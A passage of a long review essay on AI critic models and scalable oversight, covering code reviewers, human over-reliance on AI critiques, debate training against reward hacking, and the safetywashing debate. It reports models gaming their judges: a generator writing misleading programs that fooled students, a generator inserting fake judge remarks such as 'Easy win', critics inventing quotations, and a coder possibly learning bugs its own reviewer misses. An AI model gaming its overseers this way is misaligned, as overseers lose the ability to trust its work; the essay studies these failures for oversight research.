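Some of the success may come from memorization, because the projects are public and the later fixes could have been in a model's training data. On another 800 requests from one company's private code, the agents performed as much as 25.5% worse. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that an agent can't recognize without more information about the project. The agents seldom ran code, even though they could, and sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change. The main score also doesn't penalize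 false alarms, so an agent could get a perfect score while making four wrong comments for every real bug.

### Different critics for training and for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker that scores code during training and a reviewer that comments on code for programmers need different designs, even though both look for mistakes.

| | Checker used in training | Reviewer for people |
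|---|---|---|
| Priority | Catch as many mistakes as possible | Avoid false alarms |
| Knowledge of the task | Can have extra information about what the code should do | Often has to guess what the programmer intended |
| Effect of a wrong complaint | Good code gets too low a score | A person wastes time and trusts the reviewer less |

Given 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty, a sensitive critic might flag 95 of the faulty programs and 180 of the sound ones. It could work well as a source of rewards because it penalizes 95% of faulty programs and only 20% of sound ones. But a programmer reading its complaints would find about two-thirds of them wrong. A more cautious critic might flag 60 faulty programs and 9 sound ones. It would miss 40 faulty programs, but 87% of its complaints would be right, so people would have a reason to read them.

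Using the same critic to help people and to train models could make it worse at both. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to pass its checker may start to write overly cautious or stylized code, which would frustrate users and make reviews less useful. OpenAI therefore trains code review as a separate task, designed around how programmers work, and monitors how well the reviewer grades Codex's own code.

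In 2022, OpenAI planned to use the same critiques to help people and to improve the training signal. By 2025, it described automated checks for training and a separate reviewer for people. OpenAI calls the training checks reward models but doesn't say whether they write critiques, so it is unclear whether a descendant of CriticGPT supplied the rewards. Still, the separation suggests that a critic's success with programmers is weak evidence of its value in training.

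### One model writes and reviews the code

OpenAI treats writing and reviewing code as separate tasks but uses the same underlying model for both. Saunders and colleagues had also used one model for both jobs. OpenAI expects the two abilities to improve together.

A model may overlook the same mistake when writing code and when reviewing it. It could also learn to write code that its own reviews don't flag. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code. They conclude that it is similarly effective on both.

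That comparison could easily miss the danger. If Codex learned to write bugs that its reviewer overlooks, the reviewer would make fewer comments, just as it would if Codex made fewer mistakes. The hidden bugs wouldn't affect the share of comments that authors act on, because the reviewer wouldn't have commented on them.

OpenAI also tested how much computation the reviewer needs, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the severe problems, which supports the idea that checking can take less computation than writing. But it found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. The test can't reveal mistakes that OpenAI's reviewers consistently miss, because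 an earlier reviewer had found every problem in it.

A reviewer from another developer might miss different errors, but such checks seem uncommon. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent was the first to review agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent was reviewing its own work.

### Relying on the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review with no complaints as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer this way, though few problems seemed to be being missed as a result.

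Agents wrote about 72% of the 39,122 review comments counted in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which looked at agent-written pull requests in popular projects. People may read code without leaving a comment, so the figure doesn't show how much human checking remains. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) announced an option for Codex in which a reviewing agent replaces many of the user's approvals.

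An AI review can also influence people who do check the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 experienced developers to review short programs with planted problems. The developers worked without a review, with one by ChatGPT, or with one that named every planted problem. The researchers told them that this last review was also generated automatically.

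Developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT reported, and they concentrated on the places it had pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but didn't find more of the serious ones. ChatGPT was using GPT-4 at the time, and a newer model would probably find more of the serious bugs. Greater accuracy alone may not make reviews faster, though. Even the perfect review didn't save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

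### Persuasive mistakes

Several experiments outside code review have examined when people accept wrong answers from AI. In their 2024 study of models that learn to mislead, Wen and colleagues gave students up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the generator whenever its program passed a problem's two easiest tests.

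After the generator was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, though hardly any more were correct. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The generator had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the students' tests and were harder to read. An ICLR blogpost by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the study's reading task and noted that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they would have been somewhat surprised if the cut-off problems explained most of the effect.

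A critic could help by proposing a harder test, but only if people can tell good critiques from bad ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers warned that raters who see a persuasive explanation may defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of using human raters.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect in their fact-checking experiments, using the sentences that their AI checker was least sure about. They compared raters' accuracy when the checker had reached the right verdict and when it had reached the wrong one:

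| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the checker's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

The full explanation helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned raters that it could mislead them. Search results and quotations helped less but did no measurable harm. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments also avoided over-reliance but didn't improve their accuracy, even when the checker was right.

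By the last round of experiments, the pool of raters was more practiced, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. This may be why the quotations no longer helped.

A code-review model that can run programs could attach a failing test to its comment. A programmer could then confirm the bug without trusting the model's explanation, much as raters could read a quotation and judge for themselves.

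*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from combining people with AI. More than 420 people answered questions about long texts, facts, specialist knowledge and possible deception. GPT-5 mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using people's answers when the model seemed unsure raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

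On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study because people didn't do measurably worse when the model was wrong. But the suggestions did little to help them catch the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a person check a model's work. The participants weren't experts, and they saw suggested answers rather than critiques, so a specialist reading a specific criticism might do better.

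The researchers also tried having the model split questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped with some questions about long texts, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model made subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A critic could similarly check every detail of an answer without checking what matters most.

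### Critiques of critiques

If people find a critique hard to judge, a model could criticize the critique too. A different team, also Wen and colleagues, explored this idea in their 2025 experiments on recursive self-critiquing. They hypothesized that each further level of criticism would be easier to judge than the one before.

When people wrote all the answers and critiques, a third level of criticism still raised accuracy, from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics and from 60.9% to 67.2% in English. The results were less consistent when Qwen2.5 models wrote the material and people gave only the final answer. On these harder questions, people had scored 44% in mathematics and 34% in English without help.

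| Task and model | Two AI answers | Plus critiques | Plus critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The last level helped in only one of the four cases. Each question counts for about 1.6 points, so many of these differences amount to two or three questions, and the experiment can't show how many levels are best.

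The models' own limitations may explain why the extra levels added so little. Wen and colleagues also had models do the whole task without people. On questions it often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B almost always gave the right answer after comparing two correct answers. When only one of the two answers was correct, it was right 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both were incorrect, it was right only 1.1% of the time.

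A person who reads several levels of criticism from such a model may take agreement between the levels as confirmation, even though the model has mostly repeated its first mistake. DeepSeek later trained a meta-verifier specifically to check critiques, but didn't test whether those checks helped people judge the proofs.

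## Training a generator against a critic

A generator rewarded according to a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests whether a critic can prevent this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model judges the answers and its verdicts supply the rewards. The researchers trained a generator and a critic together in a short version of the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018.

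### One model in two roles

The same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. (The paper calls them Alice and Bob.) The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays unchanged throughout. The judge can solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the training a weaker model judges a stronger one. Each round has five steps:

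1. The generator solves a competition math problem. It can reason privately first, but the critic and the judge see only the written solution.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes favor the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
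5. Training updates the shared model, with about half of each batch going to each role.

These rewards encourage the critic to attack even a correct solution. The researchers usually prompted it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm solutions that had no real flaw. But a critic that does so may lose all eight votes and get nothing, while one that invents a flaw and wins two votes gets 0.25. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Prompting it openly to make the strongest case against the solution led to the same behavior.

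### Measuring the judge against known answers

If the average reward rises, the generator may be solving more problems, or the judge may be accepting more wrong solutions. On math problems, researchers can tell the difference by comparing each verdict with a known answer. In the runs with a judge, they used these answers only for measurement, not for training.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. It accounts for both the wrong answers the judge approves and the right answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The researchers treated a falling MCC as reward hacking.

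Suppose a generator always solves 75 problems out of 100, but gradually learns to write more convincing solutions. These figures are invented:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that the judge approves | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions that the judge approves | 10 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
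| Judge's MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The reward goes up although the generator is no better at math. The judge's accuracy still looks decent, but a judge that approved every solution would score 75%. The MCC drops much further than accuracy because the judge now catches only 3 of the 25 wrong solutions.

Something similar happened when DeepMind trained the generator without a critic. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The generator learned to add remarks to its solutions written as if by the judge or a critic, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

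In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it already, and the right answer is 704. The judge approved the generator's solution, which included the comments "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win" even though this run had no critic.

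Tricks like this may carry over easily to new problems because they work on any problem. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, a generator trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward between new and familiar problems was smaller for a generator trained to earn reward from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does.

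### A small gain and a more stable judge

The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems held back for testing.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers gives a rough upper limit. The critic closed a little under half of the gap between that limit and the judge alone:

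share of the gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the result for true answers comes from a single run, compared with three runs without a critic and four with a critic. At the researchers' lower bound for the true-answer result, 75.85%, the critic would have recovered about 66% of the gap. They also calculated a 99.87% probability that the peak was higher with the critic than without it, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

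The researchers consider the judge's stability more important than the two-point gain. They could find each peak only by checking the generator against known answers. A developer training a model to write research reports has no answer key, and the reward keeps rising after quality begins to fall. Without a critic, the developer could therefore train for too long and get a worse model without knowing it.

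With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The generator's accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so stopping late would lower it only slightly. A developer who has to guess when to stop could therefore gain more than two points from using the critic.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to improve the generator's solutions. They don't report a similarly slowed run without a critic. They tried two other ways of helping the judge, and both failed. Showing it two solutions to choose between led to faster hacking, and making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

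### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs without word limits, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer text. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every time. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. If a judge rejects every solution, correct solutions earn no more reward than wrong ones, so training no longer favors them.

The researchers think debate training probably leads to this unless something restrains the players. To counter it, they reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the word limit. The drawback is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

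The critiques varied in quality. In one problem, the generator had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers met the conditions at that bound, and the judge checked this and ruled against the solution. Other critiques were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

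The critic's bluffing worked better when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic easily swayed this judge by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator write a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable. It also raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage.

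*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model as generator and critic on easier math problems, with a weaker model as judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version that gave the critic the last word, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the closing statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

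The DeepMind researchers point out that the Qwen3 model had almost mastered its problems before training, and that Wells and colleagues had restricted its reasoning, probably for this reason. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. DeepMind's strict word limits may also have mattered, since the critic used by Wells and colleagues could write much more. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive.

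A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, explains that the judge only has to favor correct answers on average. For example, a judge that approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones is far too harsh, but correct solutions still receive five times as much reward on average as wrong ones.

Training may not always tolerate a judge's errors this well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyzed learners that see only a judge's verdicts on debates, never the right answers. They proved that for some problems, each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers, whereas the error rate of a model trained on ordinary labeled examples can approach the share of wrong labels. They also constructed a case in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at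 all, while cooperating ones learn after a limited number of mistakes. These are worst cases and don't predict how often a model like Gemini would have these problems.

A judge also may not accept a flaw even when the critic finds and names it. DeepMind trained the critic separately, using known answers and a fixed generator. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade.

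### When a critique helps a judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined why critiques help some judges and not others. It tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training the models. The stronger model in each pair wrote and criticized the answers, and the weaker one judged them. Unlike DeepMind's critic, the critic in this study could agree with an answer and still win.

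The researchers compared these verdicts with the ones the judge gave when the generator defended its answer unopposed. They scored the judge by averaging its F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect answers. They also read samples of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
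|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. Because the two conditions held or failed together, these five pairs can't show which one matters more. The gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair.

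In the pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Of these two errors, approving a wrong answer is more harmful in training. A single critique was enough, since adding rebuttals left 94 to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

Arcadia Alignment tried to predict the effects of training without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored each solution-critique pair. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a larger sample simulates training the generator harder, and choosing the most damaging critique simulates training the critic.

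Choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought almost no further improvement. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mostly by making the average score more stable. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

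These results suggest that a critic may not need training, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that choosing among 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the critic than a long training run, in which the generator has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia's researchers accept that their method is weaker than real training and consider the question open.

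They noticed that stronger critiques helped most when the critic could work out a specific case in which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. The formula gives 6 for two points connected to a central starting point. One critique also calculated 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

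The right number is 5. The formula was wrong, so the second critique led the judge to the correct verdict, but the critique's arithmetic was also wrong. Like some of CTRL's critiques, it could succeed in training despite being inaccurate.

### Better oversight and a more capable model

DeepMind's gain from 72.6% to 74.7% can count equally as progress in oversight and in capability. A weaker model supervised a stronger one more reliably, and the stronger model learned to solve more problems without an answer key. A developer with no interest in oversight would want the same result. The two kinds of progress can't be separated in this experiment, because the better verdicts were valuable for producing a better generator.

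In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say their main motive is safety. A coding agent that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn to disregard people's intentions elsewhere too, and a critic could help by catching the tampering. The study didn't test this. In the closest experiment, the researchers instructed the generator to hide an error in each solution. During training, the generator learned to ignore the instruction both with and without a critic, perhaps because correct solutions were an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test.

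Once training is over, DeepMind's researchers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, and accept that the critic may lie as long as the generator's answers improve. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, had marked CriticGPT down for made-up problems because people would read its reviews. In DeepMind's plan, people write the rules of the debate and audit the results but don't judge individual answers.

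No person judged the debates in this study, so it can't show whether the critiques would help a human rater. The judge was closely related to the model it supervised, and people have different weaknesses. They might lose patience with a long critique that would have persuaded Gemini, or believe an invented quotation without checking it. For tasks without known answers, the researchers suggest using a more powerful model instead of an answer key to measure progress, but that wouldn't test the effect on people either.

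## Did oversight research on critics make models more capable?

Training with a critic made Google DeepMind's generator better at mathematics, and learning to write critiques has made other models better at answering questions. Neither result shows that oversight research caused these gains. Researchers who wanted to help human raters may have shown developers how to build better rewards, but developers might have found the same methods on their own.

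### The case for an influence

OpenAI's critic studies gave other developers data and findings they could use. Saunders and colleagues released tens of thousands of critiques, revisions and judgments, along with evidence that large models could write critiques people found useful. They also recommended uses beyond helping raters, and called teaching models with people's written feedback "a very promising direction". Someone who compares two answers often spends several minutes on it and gives the developer one bit of information, which answer is better, while a written critique can name the problem.

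In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues added a method for training critics using planted bugs. A company that wanted a better automatic code checker could use all of this research even if it didn't care about human raters.

Researchers who later trained critics to provide automatic rewards often cite these studies. Judging how much the studies influenced their work requires looking at what they kept from them.

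### What later researchers kept and dropped

The fullest evidence on this question is in the paper on CTRL, a method that rewards a critic when another model uses its critique to fix a program. Xie and colleagues begin the paper with Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods in which a model criticizes its own output, and present CTRL as a way to make such self-improvement succeed. They cite OpenAI's summary study as an example of scalable oversight. They cite CriticGPT when explaining why they chose code, and again as a critic that learned from human feedback.

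They dropped most of CriticGPT's recipe. They used software tests to decide which critiques had worked, so they didn't need contractors to plant bugs or rank reviews. They tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for CriticGPT, but found it unstable for this purpose and switched to one from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics. They took their programming problems from a public collection called TACO and trained on critiques written by a model, so they used none of OpenAI's released data.

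| Later work | Link to OpenAI's critic studies | What replaced the rater who reads critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Its researchers call the summary study's methods very similar to their own | A model that revises its own answer |
| Critic-RM, 2025 | Its researchers cite both studies, but treat CriticGPT as an extension of using models as judges | A reward model |
| CTRL, 2025 | Its researchers cite both studies and follow CriticGPT in choosing code | A generator and software tests |
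| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Its researchers cite neither study | A generator rewarded by a verifier |

Researchers may cite a study they didn't need, or know of one they don't cite, so citations alone don't show how much oversight research influenced later work. The record does support a modest influence on CTRL, in the choice of task and perhaps in the confidence that training a critic was worth trying.

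*Critique-RL* shows how easily a task can serve a new purpose. In one experiment, its researchers trained a critic on summaries of news articles, a task much like OpenAI's in 2022. A reward model scored each summary before and after revision, whereas OpenAI had used people. The critic was rewarded for estimating the first score accurately and for leading to a better revision. The similarity alone doesn't show that the researchers took the task from OpenAI.

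### Would other groups have built critics anyway?

Anyone with access to a good language model could ask it for a critique. Saunders and colleagues noted in 2022 that the publicly available InstructGPT models could already write good critiques when prompted with few or no examples. Researchers had also used people's written feedback to improve image models, programs and summaries before OpenAI's study appeared.

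*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, published a month before CriticGPT, shows that critiques from prompted models could improve a small reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped most on reasoning, but critiques from Mixtral and Command R+, which anyone could download, also raised the reward model's accuracy by 12 and 15 percentage points, respectively.

However, one of the paper's six authors, Jon Ander Campos, had discussed the 2022 project with OpenAI's team, who thanked him in their acknowledgments, so the paper was not a completely independent invention. Ankner and colleagues published their critique-writing reward model in August 2024, less than two months after the CriticGPT paper. That left them little time to build on CriticGPT, though they could have drawn on the 2022 study.

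Research on reward models also led toward models that write critiques. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how models learn from rewards, discusses critiques as the output of generative reward models, which judge answers in writing. One of its examples is Auto-J, a 2023 model that could assess a single answer or compare two. Researchers had ordinary reasons to want such models. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a reward model trained on them can learn to reward superficial features of the answers.

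Prompting a model to critique its own work didn't always help. Qwen2.5-Coder barely improved with its own critiques, but it improved more when Xie and colleagues either trained a critic or showed the untrained model the results of tests. A developer who already has tests during training could therefore have done without a trained critic, at least for a single round of revision.

Developers would therefore probably have started using critics in training even if OpenAI had never studied human raters, but how much later is unknown.

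### Where the researchers went next

The people who studied critics had worked on training commercially useful models from the start. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), Irving started a team at OpenAI in 2018 to train language models with human feedback, and that team later produced the summary critic. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and Leike succeeded Christiano in 2021. Some members had meanwhile begun applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, and they became a separate team.

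Several people link the two critic studies. Leike co-wrote both. Jeff Wu was a joint lead author of the first and commented on the second, while Michael Pokorny commented on the first and was a joint lead author of the second. John Schulman, whose team Christiano believes built ChatGPT, gave feedback on both papers. People close to OpenAI's main product therefore knew about critics, which makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that OpenAI used them for that product.

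The later careers are only partly documented. McAleese and Leike worked on prover-verifier games, which OpenAI published in July 2024. A note in the CriticGPT paper describes Leike's contribution as done while at OpenAI, so he had left by the time the paper appeared. Trębacz later helped build the Codex code reviewer and, in 2026, a reviewing agent that approves some of Codex's actions.

A researcher who changes projects brings skills and opinions but may not bring the method. Trębacz is an example, because the Codex team said that CriticGPT had influenced their approach but wasn't suitable for deployment. Without that statement, an outsider could easily have concluded that Codex's reviewer was CriticGPT under a new name. Evidence that a later system uses an earlier method has to come from a description of the later system, such as DeepSeek's account of how its verifier supplied rewards.

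### Christiano's defense

Defenders of this research can accept that it makes models more useful. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ultimate goal of scalable oversight is to help people evaluate outputs "in order to train better and safer policies", where a policy is the model being trained. If raters reward the faulty remove_negatives function, the generator becomes less useful, because its code fails, and less trustworthy, because its code looks right when it isn't. A critic that exposes the bug helps with both problems.

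The safety benefit should matter more as models improve and their mistakes become harder to spot. On this view, if researchers refused to build better evaluation, companies would still train models, but on worse judgments.

McAleese and colleagues also argued that people will need to know whether they can trust particular outputs even if developers stop using RLHF. Critics are therefore useful outside training, as the Codex reviewer now is.

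Christiano had welcomed the summary study in 2022. He considered AI help in noticing subtle problems with AI behavior a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems, and he thought the study was probably the best published example of such help on a realistic task. But he found the benefit small so far, and he thought the study did not yet convincingly show that the approach would work in practice. He thought the clearest test would have been whether critiques made people's ratings faster and more accurate.

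His 2023 essay defends the older work on RLHF, and much of its argument also applies to critics. He wrote that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train the model to act in ways they rate highly. He argued that researchers had to make the basic version work before they could study how it fails or test improvements such as debate. He also thought that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

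The future work he was excited about included training models to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge the results, including by giving people better tools. He expected this to make models more useful too, and so to draw the same objections as RLHF. He did not consider all such work good by default, and wrote that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

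That argument is still incomplete for critic models, because nobody has published a comparison of generators trained on assisted and unassisted human ratings. Christiano also conceded that much of the follow-up work to RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something else. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models about a hundredth of the size that turned out to be necessary. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to criticize realistic work.

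### The acceleration objection

The main objection is that safety research that makes AI more useful also brings dangerous AI closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

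Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realized how good language models already were. He thought ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had a similar effect. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Christiano suggested that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days.

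These guesses are about RLHF and one very successful product, and neither man gave a figure for critics. Critics refine one part of RLHF, so by Christiano's reasoning their effect should be even smaller. That conclusion could change if a confirmed account showed that the "universal verifier" OpenAI reportedly built came from the critic studies.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His point about timing also weakens the defense that Meta or DeepSeek would eventually have trained critics without OpenAI's example, since the example may still have saved them time.

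Habryka was unconvinced that RLHF was inevitable. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff came partly from OpenAI, he knew of no lab focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He would have been more convinced if teams with no connection to Christiano's had built one. Critic models come closer to that standard, since groups at Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all trained models that judge answers in writing. But most of this work came after OpenAI's papers, so it doesn't clearly show that these groups would have developed critics without them.

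*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the objection aimed at oversight research in particular. In this version, a developer whose models outgrow ordinary raters will need better supervision just to keep improving them, so scalable oversight would be capabilities research for a later stage of AI development. If so, the small effects of the early critics are weak evidence about later effects, because the method would matter most once human ratings stop being good enough. The paper lists this among several "dubious" intuitive arguments, alongside the opposite argument that nobody can supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight.

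Critics can also be dangerous when they aren't used to train other models. McAleese and colleagues pointed out that a model that is good at finding bugs could help attackers who have a program's source code, but they didn't believe CriticGPT was good enough to change the balance between attackers and defenders.

More recent papers on critics tend to state a purpose without settling this dispute. In 2025 Xie and colleagues wrote that they had identified no immediate societal concerns needing specific attention, and their short impact statement doesn't mention acceleration. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, gives safety as the main motive for the work.

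### Applying the safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace such arguments with a measurement. They use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Their test asks whether a safety benchmark mostly ranks models by how capable they are:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge.
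2. Combine these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum along which the models differ most. For chat models, this captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the rankings agree.

Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Two question sets common in oversight experiments had higher correlations, GPQA at 77.7% and QuALITY at 88.8%. They concluded that many oversight methods tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

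Critique ability would probably score high as well. In *CriticEval* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo rarely wrote a poor critique, while the much weaker Llama-2-70B-Chat usually did. Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues compared critiques from three sizes of Qwen model, all of which could see test results. Averaged over three generators, the smallest model's critiques reduced the number of problems solved by about 14%, while those from the larger two raised it by about 14% and 16%. OpenAI's critics also improved with size.

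But the result would depend on what one measures. Suppose researchers test five critics on the same flawed answers. They record the share of all flaws that each critic names, and the share of the flaws it detects that it also names. These figures are invented:

| Critic, from least to most capable | Flaws named, out of all flaws | Flaws named, out of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% |
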